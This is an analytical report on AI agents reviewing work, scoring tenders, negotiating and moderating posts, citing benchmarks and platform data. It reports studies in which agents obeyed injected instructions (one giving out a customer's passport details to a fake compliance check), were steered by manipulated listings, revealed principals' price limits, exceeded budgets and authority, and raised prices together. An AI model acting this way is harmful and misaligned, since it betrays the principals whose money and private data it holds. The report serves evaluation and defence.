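Another method estimates how many faults remain in a batch of work by comparing what two reviewers found. Biologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, then checking how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose reviewer A finds 30 faults and reviewer B finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. B has found 18 of A's 30 faults, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all faults, then its 24 are 60% of the total, which must be 40. In general,

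estimated total = (A's faults × B's faults) / faults in common = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different faults, so about 4 remain. Someone has to confirm the reports before making this estimate, because a false alarm that both reviewers raise would count as a fault they both found.

The estimate assumes that B is no more likely to find a fault because A found it. This assumption fails when the two agents' errors are correlated. Suppose the batch contains another 20 faults of a kind that neither agent can recognise. The agents still find 30 and 24 faults, with 18 in common, so the estimate is still 40. But the true total is 60, so they have missed 24 faults rather than the 4 implied by the estimate.

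The estimate is also too low when some faults are merely harder for both agents to find. Suppose there are 100 faults, and each agent finds 90% of the easier half and 30% of the harder half. Each finds 60, and on average they have 45 in common. The formula gives a total of 80. Together the agents have found 75 different faults, so they appear to have missed 5 when they have actually missed 25.

The same happens with human reviewers. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, compared several versions of this method on documents that professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

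Two AI reviewers will probably give an even lower estimate. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had scientists examine criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The overlap between two reviewers' criticisms was 21.0% when both were AI and 3.1% when both were people. Some of the difference may be because the AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, which could have led them all to choose the most obvious ones. But a large overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many faults remain, whatever the cause, so agents that tend to make the same criticisms will make the work look cleaner than it is.

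Two lists alone can't show whether the reviewers are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in counting disease cases. Hospital doctors who record a diagnosis often also report it to a second register, so the two lists overlap more than independent lists would. The paper recommends using at least three sources. A principal with only two AI reviewers should treat the estimate as a minimum. Replacing one of them with a person or an automated test would probably make the estimate more accurate.

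### Where planted faults mislead

A principal can measure how often two agents miss the same faults by planting a known number of them. Say agent A finds 75% of 40 planted faults and agent B finds 60%. If their errors are independent, they should miss about 4 of the same faults. If they miss 8 of the same faults, their errors are probably correlated.

However, planted faults tend to be easier to find than natural ones. Briand and colleagues cite this objection to the method, which they trace to a researcher named Mills, who added artificial faults to software before testing it.

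Mahmud compared natural and planted faults in 42 hardware designs. Each design had one version with a mistake that a language model had made while writing it, and another in which a program had deliberately changed one operation. The 12 reviewing models missed 28 of 504 natural faults (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). A test with only planted faults would have made the false acceptance rate look about a third of its true size. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while a language model's own mistake is part of code generated to look right.

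A more realistic approach is to let an agent make its own mistakes. *BugPilot* (2025) had a coding agent add features to existing software and kept the changes that accidentally broke something. It also had the agent introduce bugs on purpose, but those were simpler and less varied. The accidental bugs were the hardest for all three models tested.

A maintainer could do the same with the agents that contributors use, by giving them real tasks and keeping the bad results. If the contributing and reviewing agents tend to miss the same kind of fault, these results will probably also include examples of it, whereas a person planting faults by hand may never think of it.

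Submissions that are supposed to be good may also contain accidental faults. Dong read the auditor's objections to "clean" reports and data and found that some were correct, because real defects had arisen while Dong was preparing the test. An evaluator who trusted the answer key would have counted those objections as false rejections.

The opposite mistake, labeling correct work as faulty, makes a reviewer look too lenient. Mahmud found six "faulty" designs that worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of how the simulator ran them. They accounted for half of the apparent misses. Some of them had also made the models seem especially likely to miss one code generator's bugs, but that pattern disappeared once Mahmud removed them.

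### Repeated runs of the same cases

Repeating the same few cases can make a chance difference look like evidence. In Kwon's test, each version of the review pipeline ran three times on each of eight cases. A version in which the agents looked at the code twice found the planted fault in 22 of 24 attempts, while a version with a single look found it in 14.

The 24 attempts were three at each of eight cases, and repeating a case usually gave the same result. Across the four versions in the study, 21 of the 32 combinations of case and version succeeded either every time or never. The attempts are therefore weaker evidence than 24 independent ones, for which a difference this large would arise by chance only 1.7% of the time, below the usual 5% threshold.

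Kwon therefore compared the versions case by case. The version with two looks did better on five cases and tied on the other three. If the second look made no difference, each of the five would be equally likely to favour either version. All five would favour the same version in 2 of 32 possible outcomes, or 6.25% of the time, so the result is no longer significant. Kwon had made four comparisons, and correcting for that raised the figure to 25%.

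The second look may still help, since a test with eight cases would detect only a very large effect. Kwon calculates that 12 to 25 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference, if the better version wins on 30–60% of them and never loses. Rerunning the same eight cases wouldn't achieve this, because it would mostly repeat answers Kwon already had.

The same problem can arise without repeated runs. An agent may miss all twenty faults planted in one file because it never opens that file, and ten submissions from one contributing agent may contain the same misunderstanding. A maintainer who compares two reviewing agents should spread the cases across files, contributors and kinds of fault, and treat closely related cases as a group when calculating uncertainty.

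## Buying and selling through agents

In a *tender*, the buyer publishes what it wants and how it will score bids, suppliers' agents submit bids by a deadline, and the buyer's agent scores them. In a *negotiation*, the two sides' agents exchange offers until they agree or one walks away. A tender is much like paper review, because an agent judges submitted text. In a negotiation, each agent also makes offers, so it can cost its principal money through what it reveals or accepts.

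### Scoring bids in a tender

Since 2024, UK government guidance to central buyers has allowed suppliers to use AI when they write bids. It suggests that buyers ask whether suppliers used AI, without scoring the answer, and check that the supplier can deliver what the bid promises. As with research papers, an agent that reviews bids shouldn't see this answer, because the answer could affect the score.

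Under the Procurement Act 2023, most UK public buyers must send each bidder they assess a summary explaining its scores against the published criteria. An agent can draft the summary, but the buyer would struggle to defend a score that none of its staff could explain.

Small changes in a quality score can decide who wins a contract. Suppose quality counts for 60% of the total score and price for 40%, and a bid's price points are 40 × (lowest price / its own price).

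| Bid | Quality score | Quality points | Price | Price points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 48.0 | £100,000 | 38.0 | 86.0 |
| B | 74 | 44.4 | £95,000 | 40.0 | 84.4 |
| B, rewritten | 77 | 46.2 | £95,000 | 40.0 | 86.2 |

A wins by 1.6 points. If B's supplier has a model rewrite the bid and the quality score rises by 3, B's total rises by 1.8 points and B wins by 0.2, although its offer is the same. A would have to cut its price by about £4,500 to gain 1.8 points.

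A rise of 3 points is plausible, because the average gain in Baumann and colleagues' rewriting experiment was 0.45 on a scale of 1 to 10, which equals 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Rewriting may affect bids differently.

### Close scores

If rewriting a bid can add *d* points to its quality score, it can change the result whenever the winning margin is below 0.6*d*. The buyer can estimate *d* by having a model rewrite some old bids without changing their facts, then scoring both versions. If the rewritten bids typically gain 3 points, the buyer should order a second marking whenever the margin is below 1.8. The buyer should set this threshold before opening the bids, so that staff can't order a second marking only when their favourite loses.

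Chance also matters when scores are close. If the agent's quality score for the same bid varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap between two totals has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2 × 2, or about 1.7 points. If A's true lead is 1.6 points, a single marking of each bid will put B ahead about 17% of the time. Averaging four independent markings of each bid reduces this to about 3%.

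Averaging several scores from the same agent doesn't remove the effect of rewriting, because each score will tend to include it. When the result is close, a person should mark both bids without seeing the agent's scores. Marking only the winner again would be unfair, since its score could fall by chance while the loser's stayed the same.

Making less of the score depend on prose is better still. If half of the quality marks came from delivery records and a sample task, the rewrite would add 0.9 points to B's total instead of 1.8, and A would keep the contract by 86.0 to 85.3.

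Marking in coarse steps can make the problem worse. Suppose a buyer scores each answer 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and one answer carries 20% of the total marks. Each step on that answer adds 5 points to the total, so if the answer is near a boundary, slightly better wording could decide who wins the contract. The buyer can score each answer several times and have a person mark any answer whose score varies.

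### Price collusion between suppliers

This scoring formula can't detect a general rise in prices, because it compares each price only with the lowest. If A and B both charged 20% more, A would still win by 86.0 to 84.4, and the buyer would pay £120,000 instead of £100,000.

Suppliers' agents might raise prices together without any agreement between the suppliers, as pairs of agents did in Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments. Tenders give agents fewer chances to learn than the experiments did, especially if bids stay secret, though public buyers often publish the winning price. Larger groups of agents barely raised prices in the experiments, so a buyer can guard against collusion by attracting more bidders. It can also prepare its own cost estimate before it sees any bids.

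The formula also lets a losing bid affect who wins. Suppose B has rewritten its bid, and a third supplier, C, bids £70,000 and scores 50 for quality. C loses with 70 points, but its low price cuts A's price points to 28.0 and B's to 29.5. A now wins by 76.0 to 75.7, whereas B would have won without C.

This could happen without anyone intending it. But A could also arrange for an ally to submit the losing bid, and agents make an extra bid easy to write. Scoring prices against a fixed figure, published in advance, would stop one supplier's price from changing another's points.

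### Whether a negotiating agent serves its principal

An agent can get a deal and still fail the person it acts for. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measures such failures with a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. It covers five duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others:

- *Loyalty:* never accept terms worse than the principal's limit.
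- *Obedience to authority:* ask first when the principal wants to approve an offer or the release of a document.
- *Confidentiality:* don't reveal the principal's limit, sensitive facts or bargaining weaknesses.
- *Candour:* make no false claims of fact on the principal's behalf.
- *Diligence:* pursue the available remedies, such as asking for a supervisor when a company refuses to move.

An agent achieves *faithful success* if it reaches the right outcome without breaching any of the first three duties. The right outcome is a deal within the principal's instructions if one is possible. Otherwise, as in 10% of scenarios, the agent should walk away.

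The test has 252 situations, including refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. In each one, the agent faces seven versions of its opponent, six that each use a different pressure tactic and one that cooperates. In 30% of situations, the person the agent represents tightens the limit partway through.

The opponent is a fixed program, so every agent faces the same one. It improves its offer when the agent sends relevant evidence or, in some cases, asks for a supervisor. If the agent reveals its limit, the program offers exactly that amount and stops conceding.

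Liu ran 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) on 1,435 scenarios and compared them with simple rule-based agents. The table shows a few results. Surplus is the share of the possible gain that the agent won for its principal. If a seller will accept no less than $100 for a bicycle and a faithful agent could get at most $150, a sale at $120 has a surplus of (120 − 100) / (150 − 100), or 0.4.

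| Agent | Reached a deal | Faithful success | Average surplus | Revealed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rule-based agent | 82% | 92% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 82% | 75% | 0.32 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74% | 50% | 0.16 | 33% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 70% | 40% | 0.16 | 48% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 44% | 6% | −0.01 | 80% |

The first two agents reached deals equally often, but the rule-based one won more than twice the surplus. It shared harmless evidence, kept its limit secret, asked for a supervisor when told an offer was final, and got approval where required. Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios were generated, including which words marked a document as sensitive, so it might do worse in other scenarios. Its 92% still shows that impossible tasks didn't cause the low scores.

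Adding one sentence that revealed the limit cut the rule-based agent's surplus from 0.70 to zero. Language models made the same mistake unprompted. In one billing dispute, the company had offered a $140 credit. The model asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint if they couldn't agree "at or above $145", and it got $145. Of the 17 models, 16 revealed the limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than the limit.

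Human or AI opponents may be less ruthless. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit the other side's limit when they know it. But a principal can't count on that, particularly against a company that negotiates thousands of similar disputes.

The models also followed injected instructions in 5–57% of the episodes that contained one. Gemma-4-12B gave out a customer's passport number and home address in response to a demand disguised as an automated compliance check. Injected instructions raised the share of episodes with a breach by 16 percentage points compared with episodes where the opponent was cooperative. False deadlines and invented legal limits had almost no effect.

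An agent can resist injected instructions and still serve its principal poorly. Gemma-4-E2B obeyed such instructions less often than any other model tested, but it achieved faithful success in only 25% of scenarios, partly because it revealed its limit in 32% and exceeded its authority in 23%.

Across all the models, 48% of the 13,755 deals involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality, ranging from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Among deals reached after the principal had tightened the limit, 13% met the old limit but not the new one.

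Models that reached more deals tended to have higher rates of faithful success, so the deal rate may help a principal choose between models. But it can't show whether a particular deal was sound, so the principal still has to compare the terms with the latest limit and read what the agent disclosed.

Liu didn't test the strongest commercial models, and ran the others with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, so the percentages probably understate what the best agents can do.

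### Limits the agent can't reveal

Liu tried several remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A code check on binding actions prevented nearly all unauthorised deals but didn't significantly raise faithful success, because it didn't cover the agent's messages. Instructions from another benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of scenarios in which the agent reached a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 points.

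A principal could instead give the agent a target price and keep the true limit in a separate program, which approves or refuses each proposed deal. The agent couldn't reveal the limit because it would never have seen it. Liu didn't test this arrangement, and an opponent might still work out the limit from the offers the program refuses.

Not telling a buyer's agent the full budget may also make it bargain harder. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and property. They gave the buyer's agent the retail price and its budget, and the seller's agent the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost.

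Average discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest discount-limiting budget than at the lowest.

The highest budget was 20% above the retail price, and the lowest was 20% below the wholesale cost. Part of the gap is automatic, because an agent with a budget below the retail price has to get a discount to stay within it. But agents with large budgets also tended to accept any price they could afford, and some paid more than the retail price after telling the seller what they could spend.

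Agents also sometimes exceeded the budget in their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B did so in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, compared with under 3% for each of the stronger GPT and DeepSeek models. Since even the stronger models sometimes overspent, the payment system should enforce the budget.

### Taking the first acceptable offer

A buyer's agent sometimes contacts several sellers and can choose among their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated such a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked about prices and services, and paid for an offer.

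The agents strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. They chose it 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. At the low end of that range, when GPT-4.1 was choosing a contractor, it took the third offer 13% of the time. Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if the others are no better, but favouring it rewards sellers for answering quickly instead of improving their price or quality.

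Customers' welfare, which Bansal and colleagues measured as the value of getting what they needed minus the price they paid, fell when their agents saw 100 search results instead of three. The drop was 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. The researchers suspect that poor matches filled the agents' context windows and produced early offers that the agents accepted too soon.

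A tender avoids the race to answer first because the buyer opens all bids after the deadline. In a less formal purchase, software could hold offers until several have arrived, then show them to the agent together in random order. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested a related safeguard with several users' agents sharing a food order, and found that stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than trying again.

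Bansal and colleagues also altered some businesses' descriptions, adding either false claims, such as invented awards and customer reviews, or instructions to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to the manipulative business when its description contained such an instruction. Newer models may have different weaknesses, so buyers should test their own agents against manipulated descriptions.

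### What a stronger agent gains

Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost of having the weaker agent by comparing prices in the 39 negotiations that every pairing of models completed. Compared with having DeepSeek-R1 act for both sides, giving the buyer a weaker model raised the average price by 1–2%, and giving the seller one lowered it by 7–14%.

Zhu and colleagues call the second figure lost profit, but it measures the fall in price. The percentage loss of profit would be larger, because the seller's costs stay the same. If an item costs the seller $80 and sells for $100, a 10% lower price halves the profit. The averages also depend heavily on a few expensive properties, since the mean price was about $1.4 million. In addition, the weaker models were already old.

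Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend and traded without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got an average of $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The average price was $20.05. In one version, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and in the other, Haiku sold it to the same person for $38.

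People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If people had no preference between the models, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

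These people could compare the results of all four markets. In an ordinary sale, the bicycle's owner would see only the $38, so the disadvantage would be harder to spot. The participants were also colleagues trading inexpensive goods, and might have paid more attention to the price of a house.

Telling an agent to bargain harder didn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for them didn't pay significantly less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a later experiment in which employees' agents exchanged books. When Anthropic reran the markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

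A strong agent can still make a poor purchase if it doesn't know what its principal wants. In the book exchange, after a five-minute chat with their principals, agents predicted which of two books their principal would prefer with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

A principal can check whether its agent's model negotiates worse than others by replaying a negotiation in simulation with several models and the same instructions. If another model regularly gets better terms from the same simulated opponent, the principal may be losing money with the current one. The principal can also compare the agent's deals with independent prices for similar goods, because a simulated opponent may concede more easily than a real one.

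### One model for both sides

Giving both sides the same model removes the gap in capability but creates a possible conflict of interest. Under the Restatement, a person may act as agent for both sides of a deal only if both principals consent. The agent must deal fairly with both and tell each about the other. The agent must also disclose any facts that would reasonably affect a principal's judgement, unless that principal already knows them or doesn't want to hear them.

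The conflict is clearest when one session of a model knows both sides' limits. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $150 and a seller will accept as little as $100. Both would accept any price in between, so the agent decides how to divide the $50 between them. They could agree beforehand to split the difference, which gives a price of $125, but then each has a reason to misstate their limit. If the buyer claims a maximum of $120, the price falls to $110.

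Two separate sessions of the same model resemble two estate agents from the same firm, one acting for the buyer and one for the seller. Many US states allow this arrangement if each agent keeps their client's confidences. The comparison holds only if neither session can read the other's instructions, messages to its principal or memory. The company that runs the model may still hold both sides' records, so a principal with a valuable secret should check who can see them and how the company may use them.

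Consent is harder to obtain than with human agents, because the principals may not know that their AI agents run on the same model. A buyer and supplier who care about this should tell each other which models they use before they start bargaining.

Separate sessions can also share habits. Tan and colleagues found that copies of a model chose the same meeting place without communicating. In Project Deal, where Claude represented everyone, one agent showed something like fellow feeling. An employee had told their agent to buy itself a gift, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent expressed delight that they were going "to a fellow Claude". Nothing suggests that the seller lost money, but a principal wouldn't want such a feeling to affect the price of something valuable.

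When people share a goal, one agent for everyone may work better than a separate agent for each person. In all four environments that Paliskara and colleagues tested, including a shared budget and a group food order, groups did worse with separate agents. But a buyer and a seller want different prices, so a better result for the group could still leave one of them worse off.

The principals can test whether two copies of a model treat each other differently. They would simulate the same sale with models X and Y in all four combinations and average the prices over many runs:

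| | Buyer uses X | Buyer uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses X | $90 | $106 |
| Seller uses Y | $94 | $100 |

If the models differed only in bargaining skill, and each side's skill changed the price by a fixed amount, the two same-model prices would have the same total as the two mixed-model prices. In this invented example, the same-model prices total $190 and the mixed-model prices total $200. The $10 gap suggests that at least one model bargains differently with its own copy, but it isn't enough to tell which one or why. The gap may also arise because skill doesn't change prices by fixed amounts, so the principals should repeat the test with other goods before attributing it to the pairing.

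## Moderating posts, reports and appeals written by agents

A user's agent can submit a post, a report that someone else's post breaks the rules, or an appeal against a removal. In each case, the contributing agent works for the user and the reviewing agent works for the platform. Unlike in a sale, where the buyer and seller can each bring an agent, the platform's decision often affects someone who has no agent and may not know about the case.

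| Submission | What the reviewing agent decides | Who bears a false acceptance | Who bears a false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Whether the post may stay up | People who see a harmful post or are its target | The author of an acceptable post |
| Report | Whether the reported post should come down | The reported author, who loses an acceptable post | The reporter and anyone the post harms |
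| Appeal | Whether to restore the post | People who see a harmful post or are its target | The author, whose acceptable post stays down |

An agent that accepts submissions too readily will leave up too much when it judges posts and take down too much when it judges reports. A platform should therefore measure the agent's error rates separately for each kind of submission.

Platforms generally hold users responsible for what their agents post. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that many platforms apply their ordinary rules to AI-generated posts and hold the people who create and share them accountable. Only Reddit and X mentioned appeals when they discussed moderating such posts, and neither explained how it handles those appeals.

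### The person reported

Under the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act, anyone can report content they consider illegal. The report must explain why, give the content's exact location and usually include the reporter's name and email address. A platform may decide the report automatically if it tells the reporter it is doing so. It doesn't have to tell the post's author anything until it restricts the post. It must then give the author its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. The reporter's agent can therefore make its whole case before the author can reply.

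When in doubt, the platform also has a reason to side with the reporter. A report that makes the illegality clear counts as making the platform aware of the content, and a platform that knowingly leaves illegal content up can lose its protection from liability.

Agents make it easy to report the same post many times. Suppose a reviewing agent wrongly upholds 5% of reports against lawful posts, and 20 people's agents report one such post in different words. If the errors were independent, the post would have a 64% chance of being removed. The real chance would be lower, because an agent's verdicts on the same post tend to agree, but each new wording gives the reporters another try. The platform can prevent this by grouping the reports and deciding on them once. If the matter isn't urgent, it can also ask the author for a reply before deciding.

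A human moderator doesn't necessarily protect the weaker side. In *Power Echoes* (2026), people who used AI help to moderate disputes between merchants and consumers tended to favour the merchant. Citing an authority helped the merchant only when moderators had AI help, and one moderator trusted citations more because the AI had verified them. Moderators also tended to side against whichever party had written more. An agent can easily add citations to every report, so a person who replies without an agent may be at a disadvantage.

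### What happens when appeals become cheap

Appealing takes time, so many people don't do it, but an agent could appeal every removal. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts a day, 98% of the removals are correct, and the reviewing agent wrongly restores 5% of the correctly removed posts that are appealed. If every removal were appealed, the agent would wrongly restore 4,900 posts a day.

| Share of removals appealed | Appeals a day | Appeals against correct removals | Posts wrongly restored |
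|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 2,940 | 147 |
| 60% | 60,000 | 58,800 | 2,940 |

Wrongful restorations rise twentyfold even though the agent is as accurate as before. To keep them at 147, the platform would have to cut its false acceptance rate on appeals from 5% to 0.25%. To show with 95% confidence that it had done so, it would need to audit about 1,200 appeals against correct removals and find no wrongful restorations.

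The extra appeals also help people whose posts the platform wrongly removed. Of the 2,000 wrongful removals a day, authors would challenge 60 at the lower appeal rate and 1,200 at the higher one.

These figures assume that 2% of appealed removals are wrong, the same as for all removals, but platforms' reversal rates suggest that the share is higher. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them. *DSA appeals*, a blog analysis of official reports, gives a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, including partial reversals. In the example, the agent would restore at most 207 of 3,000 posts, or 7%. To restore 30% if only 2% of the removals were wrong, it would have to restore about 29% of the correctly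 removed posts.

It is more likely that people appeal more often when the platform was wrong. If the agent restores 30% of appealed posts, including every wrongly removed one and 5% of the others, then about 26% of the appealed removals were wrong. The example then changes as follows:

| | 3% of removals appealed | 60% of removals appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 789 | At most 2,000 |
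| Appeals against correct removals | 2,211 | At least 58,000 |
| Posts wrongly restored | 111 | At least 2,900 |
| Share of restorations that are correct | 88% | At most 41% |

The original assumption overstates wrongful restorations at the low appeal rate but makes little difference at the high one. Only 2,000 removals were wrongful, so nearly all the new appeals must concern posts that the platform was right to remove. So even if most of a platform's restorations are correct today, most could be wrong once agents write the appeals.

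### What platforms report

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, or roughly 575,000 a day. Automated systems made 94.1% of these removals without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). The company had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. According to Global Dating Insights, later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions in an earlier report, close to the 98% in the example.

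A platform's own accuracy figure may be too high. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), researchers at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the people who measure accuracy use the same rulebook and tools as the system they are checking. The researchers propose using appeals as a check. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, there were at least as many wrongful removals as reversals, regardless of who chose to appeal.

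In their illustration, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, but reverses 47,000 out of a million. If all those reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The platform could have kept its promise only if more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes.

A large increase in agent-written appeals could make this check unreliable. In the last example, the platform would restore 4,900 posts a day at the higher appeal rate, which suggests that at least 4.9% of removals are wrong. That estimate is too high because 59% of the restorations are mistakes, and the true figure is 2%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend estimating such mistakes by having someone rejudge a sample of successful appeals without knowing the earlier outcome.

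If the removal system and the reviewing agent misread a rule in the same way, few appeals will succeed and the platform will look more accurate than it is.

Outside reviewers often disagree with platforms. Users can take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA, though its decisions aren't binding. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed, the European Commission reports. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and other platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

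Users choose which cases to take to these bodies, so the percentages can't be applied to removals in general. The Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but the service was new and more people may have heard of it, so the increase isn't evidence of a surge in agent-written appeals.

### Human supervision under Article 20(6)

Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain about a platform's decision, though small companies are mostly exempt. Under Article 20(6), a platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely solely on automated means. This rule applies only to complaints, so a platform can remove a post automatically without involving staff unless someone complains.

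The wording could mean that a person must examine every complaint, or only that staff must supervise the system that decides them. Verfassungsblog (2024) favours the second reading, because the text refers to supervision and rules out only decisions based "solely" on automation. On that reading, a reviewing agent could decide most complaints while staff set its rules, check its decisions and handle difficult cases.

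The choice matters more as appeals increase. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. If a person spent one minute on each, which is very little time to consider an appeal, that would take 755,000 hours, or about 840 people working full-time for six months. A twentyfold increase in complaints would require almost 17,000 people, more than four times TikTok's moderation staff for the EU.

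Published reversal rates don't show which reading a platform follows. Article 15 requires platforms to report how many complaints they received, how long decisions took and how many decisions they reversed, but not how many complaints a person examined. Agarwal and colleagues write that automated systems now decide nearly every eligible case unless the law requires human review or oversight, and that people mostly measure the quality of those decisions. That fits the supervisory reading, but it describes moderation in general rather than how any particular platform handles complaints. A platform's terms should give more detail, since Article 14 requires them to describe human review and the complaint procedure.

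### Evidence on machine-written posts and reports

We found no study in which one person's agent submits a post, report or appeal and a platform's agent rules on it. The closest studies cover only part of this exchange.

*HateBench* (2025) compared how well automated detectors find hate speech in machine-written and human-written text. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged text that is hateful with the share of hateful text that is flagged, and has a maximum of 1. Perspective, a widely used detector, scored between 0.667 (text about gay people) and 0.933 (Christians) on machine-written text, and between 0.619 (migrant workers) and 0.847 (bisexual people) on human-written text. Detectors did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from other models. These results don't show a general bias for or against machine-written posts, and both the models and the detectors are old.

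Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested AI help for people reporting illegal posts. They gave 450 people in Germany a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and asked them to report illegal content under the right legal provision. Some participants had no AI help, some saw one AI suggestion with a reason, and others saw AI arguments for and against several provisions.

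With a single suggestion, people chose the right provision 86.7% of the time when the AI was right and 46.0% when it was wrong. With arguments on both sides, the figures were 82.0% and 74.0%. The most damaging errors were plausible ones, such as suggesting the law on incitement when the law on hate speech applied. Neither kind of help improved the explanations people wrote.

A person filed every report in this study and could reject the AI's advice, whereas an agent that reports on its own has nobody to catch its mistakes. The researchers also excluded participants who reported harmless posts, so their results can't show how often AI help leads people to report innocent users.

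### Community Notes, where agents write and people decide

The best field evidence comes from Community Notes, a system on X in which users write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note widely if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes while only people rate them. X accepted the first AI note writer in September 2025.

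The largest AI writer belongs to the Community Notes team itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that people rated helpful enough to show, while using 22% of all ratings. It achieved this partly by discarding weak drafts and deleting notes whose early ratings were poor, sometimes after only three ratings. A platform could not copy the deletion step in its appeal system, because it owes every appellant a decision.

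*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) independently compared 1,614 notes from the researchers' own AI writer with 1,332 human notes. A smaller share of the AI notes reached helpful status (13% compared with 18%), but the AI notes usually appeared later and collected fewer ratings. Individual raters gave the AI notes higher ratings, and the difference was largest among political moderates. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, but the share reaching helpful status wasn't significantly different.

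Raters marked the note as unnecessary in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer often treated jokes, satire or opinions as claims that needed correcting. An agent that writes reports could make the same mistake, and if the platform's agent also takes jokes literally, it would uphold those mistaken reports. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a platform could by adding jokes and satire to its test reports.

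Helpfulness ratings don't prove that a note is accurate, and a note adds context without removing the post. Community Notes is therefore good evidence that people can review large quantities of agents' writing, but it can't show how an agent would judge reports or appeals. X has also begun to mix the roles of writer and reviewer. In February 2026, it introduced notes that its model Grok drafts and then revises using people's ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

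### Moltbook, where agents could moderate but rarely do

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook's homepage showed a count of more than 2.8 million agents. Agents can post, comment and vote. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that they almost never downvoted posts, and it found no evidence that they enforced community norms.

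This suggests that agents with the power to moderate may not use it unless someone gives them the job. We can infer little from it about agents that a platform has instructed to apply the platform's rules. Agents don't have to link their accounts to a human operator, so it is often unclear whether two of them act for different people.

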